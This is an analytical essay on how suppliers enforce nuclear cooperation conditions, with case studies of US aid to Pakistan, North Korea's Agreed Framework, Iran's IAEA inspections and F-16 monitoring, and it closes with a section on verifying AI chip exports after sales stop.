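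Some military responses are restorative, meaning that they put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. Others are punitive and leave the cheat worse off than if it had kept its promise. Iklé thought the threat of a restorative response was too weak, because a cheat that escaped detection would gain and one that was caught would be no worse off. Suspending deliveries only until the recipient undoes the breach is close to a restorative response, so the threat to do so has the same weakness.

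Iklé doubted that governments would punish violators at all. His 1960 study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined how world opinion and the injured country might react. By 1961 he expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also expected the injured government to hesitate if a response would endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". A supplier that overlooks a breach to protect its access is making this kind of choice.

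### Mistakes and deliberate breaches

Iklé had in mind a government that cheats on purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that such cheating is rare and that most apparent breaches have other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or skill to do what it promised, or the promised change may take time.

Punishment does little when a government breaks a rule because it is unable to comply. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments had to report how much of certain chemicals they used. Four years later, only about half had reported in full. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help, which sanctions would not have provided.

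Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often governments comply in general. They assume a tendency to comply because the assumption is useful to people who draft and run treaties. They also don't recommend leniency everywhere. Police tolerate drivers on American highways averaging perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, but Chayes and Chayes expect less tolerance where national security is at stake. One of their examples is American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

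Another of their cases supports premise 3. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards. It put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had contributed to that decision. The United States protested about Krasnoyarsk for years and linked the issue to progress on future arms agreements. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

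*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments' generally good record of compliance is misleading. Governments may keep their promises because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The paper defines the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what a government promises and what it would otherwise have done, and argues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

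They support this with a model of two countries that agree to cut their tariffs from 100 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. With an interest rate of 5 percent, the threat of two periods without cooperation can enforce a 5 percent cut. But even the threat of permanently ending cooperation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

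Oil tankers are one of the best real examples of enforcement that Downs and colleagues give. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 governments began to require special ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and almost every owner complied. This isn't a clean test of enforcement, because a missing tank is also easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

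How deep a nuclear condition is depends on the government that accepts it. A promise not to build a bomb requires little of a government that never wanted one. If one of that government's laboratories files a late report, help with record-keeping makes more sense than cutting off cooperation. The same promise is very deep for a government that thinks it needs a bomb to survive. The supplier may struggle to tell the two apart, because either government may deny that it meant to break the promise, as South Korea's did in 2004.

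### How often a supplier has to respond

The following game uses invented numbers to show what deterrence requires. Supply is worth 10 to the recipient in each period, and cheating gains it 30 once. The recipient values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now. Losing supply permanently from the next period therefore costs it

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90

The supplier has a 0.5 chance of detecting the cheating. If it ends supply with probability r after detecting a breach, the recipient's expected loss is 0.5 × r × 90, or 45r. Cheating stops being worthwhile when that loss at least equals the gain of 30, so the supplier must end supply after at least two thirds of the breaches it detects.

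Now suppose the supplier always responds but suspends supply for only n periods. The recipient loses 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) if supply is suspended, but has a 0.5 chance of avoiding the suspension. The expected loss is 29.3 for ten periods and 30.9 for eleven, so the suspension must last at least eleven periods to deter a violation. If a period is a year, few governments could credibly threaten a suspension that long.

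If a recipient knows the supplier will never risk losing access, r is zero, and so is the recipient's expected loss, however good the inspectors are. When r is above zero, better detection can partly make up for a weak response. With perfect detection, r needs to be only one third.

The required response rises steeply with the temptation:

| Gain from cheating | Lowest chance of permanent cutoff after detection | Shortest suspension, if certain |
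|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 3 periods |
| 20 | 44% | 6 periods |
| 30 | 67% | 11 periods |
| 40 | 89% | 21 periods |
| 50 | Not deterrable | Not deterrable |

The game also gives some support to Chayes and Chayes. Suppose the supplier always responds with a permanent cutoff, but in each period there is a 5 percent chance that it mistakes an honest recipient for a cheat. An honest recipient expects to lose supply eventually, so future supply is worth about 62 to it instead of 90. Cheating raises the risk of a cutoff by 45 percentage points, and 45 percent of 62 is about 28. This is less than the gain of 30, so the recipient cheats. Punishing honest mistakes can therefore destroy deterrence because the recipient gets too little for behaving well, much as in Pauly's assurance dilemma.

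Real recipients don't know r, the probability that the supplier will respond to a detected breach, and have to estimate it from the supplier's past behavior. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the supplier is firm and responds to 90 percent of detected breaches, and a 30 percent chance that it is lenient and responds to 30 percent. The government estimates r at 0.72, which is just enough to deter it. Then it sees the supplier ignore another country's breach. A firm supplier would rarely do that, so the government now thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the supplier is firm. Its estimate of r falls to 0.45, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

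This is a small example of premise 3, but it assumes that the onlooker sees no special reason for the leniency. If the onlooker thinks the supplier spared the other country for a reason that doesn't apply to its own case, it learns little about how the supplier would treat it.

With the original numbers in the earlier example of what access is worth, a supplier that ignores the damage to deterrence will continue cooperating after every breach, and the recipient can predict this.

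### American aid to Pakistan, 1979 to 1990

US aid to Pakistan in the 1980s was mostly weapons and money, not nuclear technology, and it gave the United States no right to inspect Pakistan's secret plants. But Congress had attached nuclear conditions to the aid, and successive presidents had to decide whether to enforce them.

The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most American aid to countries that imported uranium-enrichment equipment without accepting full-scope safeguards. Documents published by the National Security Archive describe how the Carter administration discovered that Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, had acquired key elements of a nuclear weapons capability. Carter cut off aid in April 1979.

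That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the Symington rule for Pakistan for six years. Reagan offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over roughly the same period and agreed to sell it F-16 fighters. His administration argued publicly that Pakistan would not need nuclear weapons if it had enough conventional ones, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

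American intelligence soon gave reason to doubt this. In July 1982, after US intelligence agencies detected an increase in Pakistan's secret purchases of weapons-related nuclear technology, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the activities of Pakistan's representatives. The United States continued its aid to Pakistan after the meeting.

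By 1984 American officials were debating whether to enforce "red lines", the limits they had set for Pakistan's nuclear work. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that an official suspected the State Department had influenced the outcome of a Pakistani man's trial for nuclear smuggling because it feared upsetting relations with Pakistan. If so, the US government was weakening its own enforcement to protect the partnership.

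Congress tightened the rules in 1985. The Pressler Amendment made aid depend on a yearly certificate from the president that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. The second condition wrote part of the case for continuing aid into law. The first allowed aid to continue until very late in a weapons program, since a country could make every part of a bomb and arguably still not possess a device. Pakistan had been preparing in this way. The Nuclear Museum says that it carried out its first "cold test", which involves a nuclear device without the nuclear material, in the early 1980s and more than 20 others over the next decade.

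Another 1985 law, the Solarz Amendment, threatened aid to countries that illegally obtained nuclear goods from the United States. In July 1987 American authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani, on charges of illegal nuclear procurement. By then Pakistan had also exceeded the American limit on uranium enrichment. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut off military and economic aid. He argued that anything less would look like "business as usual", according to the National Security Archive (2013).

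Adelman lost the argument. That November, Secretary of State George Shultz's memorandum *Certification on Pakistan* (1987) recommended certifying that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear device". Reagan signed the certificates for the rest of his term, and President George H. W. Bush signed one in 1989. Several officials later said they had known at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the red lines.

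The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush decided he could no longer certify Pakistan, and most aid and arms sales stopped. This blocked delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan still had not received them in June 1995, when Senator Larry Pressler defended his amendment in the Congressional Record (1995).

Pakistan used all three escapes that Iklé described. It discouraged a response by being indispensable in Afghanistan. It seems to have got around the Pressler rule for years by stopping short of a finished device. When the United States cut off aid, Pakistan accepted the loss.

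### Whether the waivers or the cutoff did the damage

Critics of the waivers argue that they in effect permitted the programme. The United States detected many violations but for nine years punished almost none of them. A Pakistani official who had watched Washington's reaction to the events of 1982, 1984 and 1987 had good reason to put r close to zero. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, a history that draws on American archives, argues that Pakistan became a covert nuclear power well before 1990, perhaps as early as 1979. The 1979 date looks too early for a usable weapon, because the cold tests began only in the 1980s. But even a date in the mid-1980s would mean that presidents repeatedly certified a country that was already very close to a bomb.

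This reading explains why American warnings stopped working, but it doesn't show that enforcing them would have stopped Pakistan from building a bomb. Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971, started its programme in 1972, and kept going after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and the United States cut off aid in 1979. Pakistan may have valued a bomb more than anything the supplier could withhold, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. But the aid it stood to lose in 1979 was far smaller than the aid it received later, so the United States never tested its strongest threat while the programme was young.

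Defenders of engagement instead blame the cutoff, which left the United States with fewer contacts in the Pakistani army and much less to threaten Pakistan with. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the network of A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind its enrichment programme, spread nuclear weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

The timing doesn't fit well with the claim that the cutoff ended Pakistan's restraint. Pakistan tested more than seven years after the cutoff, and only after India had tested earlier the same month. In the early 1990s, after the aid had ended, Pakistani officials said they had frozen production of highly enriched uranium. Khan's network began dealing with Iran in about 1987, when American aid was still arriving, so friendly relations had not prevented those dealings. The cutoff may still have made later cooperation harder, but Pakistan's restraint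 was already incomplete before 1990, and some of it continued afterwards.

The case therefore supports premise 3 mainly for the recipient. Tolerance probably made Pakistan bolder about crossing American limits, even if it would have built the bomb anyway. There is less evidence that other governments learned to ignore American conditions. Taiwan gave up its research reactor in 1988, a few months after Adelman lost his argument, and Miller found that the threat of American sanctions was deterring new weapons programmes in the same years. Other governments could see that Washington had an unusual reason to spare Pakistan, which gave it a route into Afghanistan, and few of them could offer anything as valuable.

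### Condemn, strike or assist

A supplier that fails to stop a country from building a bomb must then decide how to treat it. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou 1996) starts from the problem that a country that builds a bomb in defiance of export controls cannot get some critical materials, which makes its arsenal more likely to be unsafe. The United States can condemn the country and keep up the controls in the hope that it will give up its weapons, strike the arsenal, or assist the country, for instance by helping it prevent accidents and theft. In the model, a government deciding whether to build a bomb can take the likely American reaction into account.

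Assisting a government is tempting once it has the weapons, but governments that expect this assistance have more reason to build them. In a made-up example of this commitment problem, both sides get a payoff of zero if the recipient does not arm.

| Response if the recipient arms | Result for the supplier | Result for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn | −50 | −10 |
| Strike | −80 | −40 |
| Assist | −30 | 20 |

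After the recipient has armed, the supplier does best by assisting it. The recipient foresees this and arms, leaving the supplier with a payoff of −30. If the supplier could bind itself to condemn, the recipient would stay unarmed and the supplier would lose nothing. Without that commitment, the threat fails because condemning would leave the supplier 20 worse off than assisting. If a strike would give the supplier a payoff of −20, perhaps because the arsenal was small and poorly defended, the supplier would prefer to strike. The recipient would then stay unarmed even without a binding commitment from the supplier.

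A supplier that continues cooperation to keep its access faces the same difficulty. Continuing may be its best choice after each breach, even though it would have done better if the recipient had expected a cutoff from the start.

Governments sometimes try to solve this problem by putting the penalty into law, as Congress did with the Pressler Amendment. But the law left it to the president to certify that the condition had been met, and he had a strong reason to do so while the war in Afghanistan lasted. His only choices were to sign a doubtful certificate or stop nearly all aid at once, and the size of the penalty gave him another reason to keep signing.

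## Suspension, termination and partial measures

The Pressler Amendment gave presidents only two choices, but most suppliers have more. A supplier usually provides several things at once, such as fuel, spare parts, training and construction, and can stop some while continuing others. It can also suspend or terminate supply, though only suspension preserves its leverage.

Between full supply and a complete halt, a supplier has at least five options:

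| Response | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new deliveries but service old ones | The supplier sells nothing new and maintains what it has already provided | American safety parts for Tarapur after American fuel stopped | The recipient keeps the use of what it has |
| Withhold only sensitive items | Ordinary supply continues | The IAEA's 2007 cut to its projects in Iran | The recipient may already have the sensitive technology |
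| Substitute another supplier | Someone else delivers under the same conditions | French fuel for Tarapur | The breach costs the recipient very little |
| Tighten conditions | Supply continues in return for more inspection | Visits to Taiwan by American specialists in 1977 | The recipient may refuse |
| Keep only the monitoring | The supplier stops other help but keeps its observers in place | American teams at Pakistani F-16 bases | Observers can report a breach but not prevent it |

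Partial measures work best when the harmful deliveries are separate from the ones that keep inspectors in place, because the supplier can then stop the harmful ones and lose little information. In North Korea in 2002, the suppliers came close to stopping the deliveries that kept inspectors in place while continuing the harmful ones.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise consider selling it power reactors, but it kept inspectors out of its newer plants until 1992. The inspectors soon found that their measurements did not match North Korea's declaration, according to *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (Hecker, 2010). Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, later visited North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon several times. In 1994 North Korea unloaded reactor fuel at Yongbyon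 containing an estimated 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. It came close to war with the United States before former President Jimmy Carter arranged a freeze.

Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea shut down its small reactor and its reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, would build two light-water power reactors and, until it finished them, supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

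The Agreed Framework postponed the hardest inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* explains that North Korea had to open everything the IAEA needed to see only once a significant part of the reactor project was complete. But KEDO would not deliver key nuclear components until North Korea had done so, which meant it was already withholding the most sensitive items. KEDO's weak point was the used fuel, because about 8,000 rods would stay at Yongbyon until those components began to arrive.

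The freeze prevented a great deal of plutonium production. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, and that the two unfinished reactors could together have made about 276 kilograms a year. But North Korea continued weapons research outside Yongbyon and obtained starter kits for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from A. Q. Khan.

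The American side fell behind on its own promises. The first reactor was due in 2003 but was unlikely to run before 2008. The two governments never opened the liaison offices they had agreed on, and the oil often arrived late.

### What North Korea admitted

James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told a North Korean vice foreign minister in Pyongyang on 3 October 2002 that the United States knew about a secret uranium-enrichment programme. The next day a more senior official, Kang Sok-ju, gave a reply that the Americans took as a confession. Washington announced it on 16 October.

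North Korea denied having confessed, and Kerr (2002), in *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*, gives both accounts. Kelly said that Kang "definitely admitted" to an enrichment programme, though he also said that he had not confronted the North Koreans with his evidence. Don Oberdorfer, a journalist who visited the North soon afterwards, heard from officials there that Kang had used the words of a later public statement, which claimed that North Korea was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and even more powerful weapons. Such a claim would probably still have worried Kelly, but it is not an admission of an enrichment programme.

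The intelligence was also less certain than it sounded. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea was building an enrichment plant that would be ready around the middle of the decade. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) recounts that by 2007 two senior American officials were conceding that the evidence was sketchy. *Did North Korea Cheat* raises the possibility that Washington had blurred the difference between enrichment to weapons grade and to lower levels, which the NPT permits under safeguards.

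That distinction does not clear North Korea of a breach. Its 1992 promise to South Korea ruled out enrichment at any level, and the Agreed Framework committed it to carrying out that promise. Hecker, who is very critical of the American response, calls the evidence of an enrichment programme overwhelming. In November 2010 North Korea showed him and two colleagues a modern centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, though the plant doesn't prove how much of the programme existed eight years earlier. In 2002 the suppliers were probably right that North Korea had broken its promise, but they knew little about how far the programme had advanced.

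### From the oil suspension to withdrawal

On 14 November 2002 KEDO announced that it would suspend oil shipments, beginning with December's, and resume them only if North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle its enrichment programme completely. The last tanker arrived on 18 November. Within days North Korea said that the Agreed Framework had collapsed and blamed the United States.

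North Korea then refused entry to half a dozen KEDO inspectors who checked where the oil went, according to CBS News' *North Korea Bars U.S. Oil Inspectors*. The loss was small, but it fits premise 5. The inspectors had access only because of the oil, and they lost that access when the oil stopped.

Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* dates the larger losses to December. On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was restarting the reactor and reopening the other frozen plants, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Two days later it wrote that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. Between 22 and 24 December it cut the seals and disrupted the cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December.

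On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, before suspending its first withdrawal. It was the first state to leave. By the end of February American officials had confirmed that the reactor was running again.

North Korea justified expelling the inspectors by linking their access to supply under the Agreed Framework. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002) quotes its letter to the IAEA, which said that the inspectors had been at Yongbyon under the framework and that their mission had "naturally drawn to an end" when the freeze ended. This was a poor legal argument, since North Korea still owed full-scope safeguards under the NPT. But the special monitoring of the frozen plants did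 come from the Agreed Framework, which had broken down.

Of the nuclear cases, North Korea in 2002 best supports premise 5. It expelled inspectors within six weeks of a supplier's decision and cited that decision as its reason. It let inspectors back in 2007 and expelled them again in April 2009, but the second expulsion followed a UN condemnation of a rocket launch.

Even so, the halt in oil shipments was probably not the only cause. President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" that January, and his administration was preparing to invade Iraq. During the October meetings, Kang said that if his country disarmed under American pressure, it would end up like Yugoslavia or the Taliban. A government with that fear might have restarted its reactor even if the oil shipments had continued.

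### The dispute over the oil decision

The day after KEDO announced the decision, Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a research group that follows Korean security, criticised it in *Tactically Smart, Strategically Stupid* (Hayes, 2002). He argued that the oil mattered little to North Korea's energy industry, so withholding it gave the United States almost no leverage. He warned that it would, however, let North Korea accuse the United States of a material breach, and would cut the time available for settling the enrichment dispute from a few months to almost none. He listed North Korea's likely responses, including restarting the reactor and recovering plutonium from the used fuel, both of which North Korea soon did.

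Hayes also noticed a problem with KEDO's terms. The oil depended only on North Korea giving up enrichment, but the same announcement put KEDO's other work under review and called for North Korea to promptly eliminate its whole nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could therefore have given up its centrifuges and still lost the reactors, as in Pauly's assurance dilemma.

Hecker and Carlin later criticized Washington, in *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point With North Korea*, for acting on an enrichment threat that would take about a decade to mature and releasing a plutonium threat that needed only a few years. The 8,000 rods held about 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. Hecker and Serbin think North Korea probably built its first bomb in less than a year. They estimate that it had enough material for four to six bombs by 2008 and about 45 by 2020.

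Some of this depends on hindsight. If the CIA's estimate had been right, the enrichment plant would have been ready in two or three years instead of ten. Even on that timetable, the plutonium was the nearer danger, because North Korea had already made it and had a plant for extracting it.

The administration argued in its defence that North Korea had broken the bargain. In March 2003 Bush said that the United States had "honored its side of the agreement" while North Korea was enriching uranium, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. He overstated American compliance, given the delays, but his point about enrichment has more force. A government that keeps paying for a freeze after it discovers a second, secret route to the bomb encourages the recipient to demand separate payment for each route. It also has to persuade its legislature to vote for the payments.

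The defenders can also draw on Hecker's own account. He and Serbin describe a North Korean strategy that combined diplomacy with weapons work and never abandoned the weapons, which suggests that more oil would have gained time and little else. Hecker and Serbin answer that time was valuable because a government's calculations can change during talks. Squassoni (2023), in *Missed Opportunities With North Korea*, a review of Hecker's book on these decisions, points out that his argument depends on North Korea being willing to cooperate if it had the right incentives. Nobody has been able to confirm that it would.

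Judged by the six premises, the case for suspension was weaker than it looked. Premise 1 was probably true, but premise 2 was doubtful because oil for power stations adds little to a bomb programme, although some people feared that the army would take it. The case therefore depended on premise 3, the message to other governments. That message was mixed, since the government that broke its promise lost its oil but gained a nuclear arsenal. The case for continuing was also stronger than one based on access alone, because the oil helped to secure a halt in plutonium production as well as the ability to monitor it.

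### What a narrower response could have kept

The oil suspension was a partial measure, since KEDO went on building the reactors. It had poured the first concrete in August 2002 and did not suspend construction until 1 December 2003. So for a year after the suppliers stopped the oil, which could not be used to make plutonium, they continued work on reactors that could eventually produce it.

*A Nuclear Dilemma*, a January 2003 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, claimed that one of the new reactors could produce enough weapons-grade plutonium for some 50 bombs in about a year. Supporters of the reactors replied that light-water reactors are harder to use for this purpose. According to Hecker and Serbin, the Clinton administration also expected the United States to control the reactors' operation and fuel supply. The unfinished reactors had no nuclear components, so they could not produce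 any plutonium.

KEDO could have used that delay to respond more narrowly, by continuing the oil shipments for six months, announcing that it would order no nuclear components, and demanding inspection of the suspected enrichment work. This would have meant supplying about 250,000 tonnes of oil. North Korea would have had less excuse to cut the seals on the used fuel. KEDO could still have suspended the oil the following summer, but no supplier could reverse the separation of the plutonium once North Korea had done it.

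In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. In August of that year, North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. Congress cut the $35 million oil budget, then restored it in October with conditions. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, the later part of the money depended on talks easing suspicions about the site. North Korea let Americans visit Kumchang-ri in May 1999. They found empty tunnels, and the freeze stayed in place.

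The comparison has limits. Inspectors can visit one suspected tunnel, but centrifuges fit in ordinary buildings, so North Korea would have had to reveal where they were, and it had denied having any. Hayes thought it conceivable, though difficult, that North Korea would freeze its enrichment work and let outsiders verify it, but he said this would take a "miracle" with a hostile administration in Washington. The narrower response might well have failed, but the suppliers would then have been roughly where the suspension put them, only some months later.

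The reactor project shows how a suspension can turn into a termination. The United States wanted to end the project in 2003. Arms Control Today's *KEDO Suspends Construction of Nuclear Reactors* reports that South Korea, which was paying for most of it, preferred a pause because the reactors might form part of a settlement. The board agreed to a one-year suspension, though a State Department spokesman had already said that the project had no future. North Korea therefore had little reason to believe that good behaviour would restart the project.

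KEDO renewed the suspension and kept a reduced staff on the site to preserve what had been built. The last 57 people left in January 2006, and KEDO terminated the project that May, after spending $1.56 billion. North Korea kept about $44.5 million worth of KEDO's equipment. KEDO's staff had stayed in North Korea for more than three years after the oil shipments stopped, but they were at Kumho, on the north-east coast, where they could learn nothing about the plutonium at Yongbyon. Keeping part of a project preserves useful access only if that part is near what the supplier needs to see.

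### Iran's technical aid and the Bushehr reactor

Suppliers separated sensitive help from ordinary help more carefully in Iran. After years of undeclared nuclear work there came to light, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 of December 2006 limited the IAEA's technical aid to Iran mainly to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The agency's board accordingly froze 22 of its 55 aid projects there, fully or partly, in March 2007. The freeze did not affect inspections, which were a separate part of the agency's work.

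The same resolution exempted light-water reactors, so Russia could continue building the power station at Bushehr. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia would supply the fuel and Iran would send it back after use. Russia delivered the first load in the winter of 2007–08, and the station began producing electricity in 2011. The return clause is meant to keep Iran from accumulating the plutonium that forms in the fuel. But used fuel has to cool for years before anyone can move it, so the plant still needs inspectors.

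Both measures were sensible by the standard of premise 2. The IAEA stopped giving the kind of aid that Brown and Kaplow had linked to weapons programmes, and Russia supplied electricity without leaving Iran a growing stock of plutonium. Russian fuel also weakened Iran's argument that it had to enrich uranium for Bushehr. But neither measure gave the suppliers much leverage over enrichment, which Iran did in its own plants. The IAEA calculated that before June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while bomb material is usually enriched to around 90 percent.

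Iran's cooperation with inspectors was not secure either. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, after the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. In March 2007, after a second sanctions resolution, it stopped giving the agency early design information about new plants. It was reacting to political pressure and sanctions, not to the loss of a few aid projects. A supplier that carefully limits its cuts may still lose access because of what other governments do at the same time.

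War then did far more damage to inspection than any cut in supply. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the timeline. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which holds that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement.

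Cooperation then partly recovered. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. By November inspectors had returned to several sites the attacks had not damaged, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. On 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution on Iran, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

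Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that, as of November 2026, inspectors had recently visited only Bushehr, in September, and had no access to any other Iranian facility. That month the board also referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. The agency says it can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material. Nobody outside Iran can therefore account for the 440 kilograms, though this is not a finding of diversion.

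Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in November that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, had just ruled out visits to the damaged plants until the war permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

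Continued Russian supply may, at most, have preserved inspectors' access to one reactor, Bushehr. Iran needs Russian fuel and expertise there, and Russia would find it awkward to run an uninspected reactor in an NPT state. But Iran also has least to hide at Bushehr, and in late 2025 inspectors were visiting other undamaged plants too, so foreign supply was not necessary for access at that stage. The material that worries the IAEA most is elsewhere.

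### Monitoring Pakistan's F-16s

American support for Pakistan's F-16 fighters is the closest example of keeping the part of a relationship that provides monitoring. When the United States agreed in 2006 to sell Pakistan new F-16s and upgrade its old ones, it wanted to keep the technology away from China, which had technicians at other Pakistani bases. According to CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare and so not a neutral source, Pakistan had to keep nearly all the new and upgraded aircraft at two bases, Shahbaz and Mushaf, and store their advanced air-to-air missiles at Mushaf. CLAWS also says American security teams would live at both bases.

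In January 2018 President Trump suspended security assistance to Pakistan. NDTV reported that the suspension was still in force in July 2019, when his administration approved $125 million of further support for the F-16 programme. The official notice, Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2019), justified the support as a way to protect American technology through round-the-clock monitoring, and provided for 60 contractors in Pakistan. The security teams could observe and report, but not train Pakistani airmen or repair the planes.

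A few weeks later Andrea Thompson, an under secretary of state, complained in a letter to the head of Pakistan's air force that Pakistan had moved F-16s and missiles to bases the United States had not approved, contrary to the terms of sale. She warned that this could expose the technology to third parties, and acknowledged Pakistan's explanation that the moves served national defence. The letter became public that December.

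The documented complaint is about where Pakistan kept its F-16s and missiles. The letter did not mention the air battle with India on 27 February 2019, though many reports treated it as a reprimand for using F-16s in that battle. According to Scroll.in, an unnamed person who had seen the letter told US News, which broke the story, that it was a response to American concerns about F-16s over Kashmir. The State Department would not discuss the letter in public, and it remains unproven whether Pakistan also broke a condition by flying the aircraft against India.

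According to Firstpost, the letter also complained that American defence staff in Pakistan had not been allowed for four years to assess security weaknesses at the bases. The United States had paid for a permanent presence and still could not make all the checks it wanted. A team at Shahbaz can notice that a plane has left but cannot inspect the base where it lands.

In February 2025 the second Trump administration released $397 million for the monitoring programme while most foreign aid was frozen. A congressional aide said the programme ensured that Pakistan used the jets against terrorists and not against India, according to Dawn's *US releases $397m for monitoring programme of Pakistan’s F-16s* (2025). This purpose is broader than that in the 2019 notice, which mentioned only the protection of technology. Observers who can only watch and report are better suited to protecting technology,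 since they cannot stop a pilot from flying towards India.

The December 2025 deal, by contrast, added to what Pakistan's air force could do and included no new monitoring. The administration notified Congress of a $686 million sale of upgrades and support that would keep the F-16s flying until 2040. Pakistan would pay from its own funds, and the sale would send no additional Americans to the country. According to the notice in Congressional Record (2025), Pakistan could protect the technology about as well as the US government could. That may be standard wording for such sales, but it is hard to reconcile with Thompson's letter of six years earlier.

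## Checking AI chips after sales stop

A power reactor eventually stops if its supplier stops sending fuel, but an AI chip has no fuel for a supplier to withhold. The chip's owner needs electricity, cooling and an occasional repair, and can often arrange all three without the company that designed the chip.

AI chips also last for years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The supercomputing centre that ran them replaced about 0.45 percent a year, and at that rate about 98 percent would last five years. The rate is based on only about five replacements a year at a single centre, but even if it were ten times higher, roughly four in five chips would still work after five years.

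Stopping sales therefore limits the recipient's growth without ending its present use. The limit still matters if others keep buying, because a rival that starts with the same computing power and doubles it every year will have eight times as much as the recipient after three years. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power. A recipient with that aim may already have enough chips when the supplier finds out. The supplier therefore still has chips to monitor after it stops selling, as with the used fuel at Tarapur.

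### The US guidance of May 2026

On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that advanced chips need an export licence if the buyer is headquartered in China, even when the unit receiving them is in another country. According to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), the department had created a loophole a year earlier by announcing that it would not enforce worldwide chip rules from the last days of the Biden administration. A chip industry source estimated that companies had since exported hundreds of thousands of chips through this loophole. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the department had already imposed the licence requirement on it by letter.

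The United States in effect paused new deliveries. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had, and it did not cut off servicing of the servers that held them.

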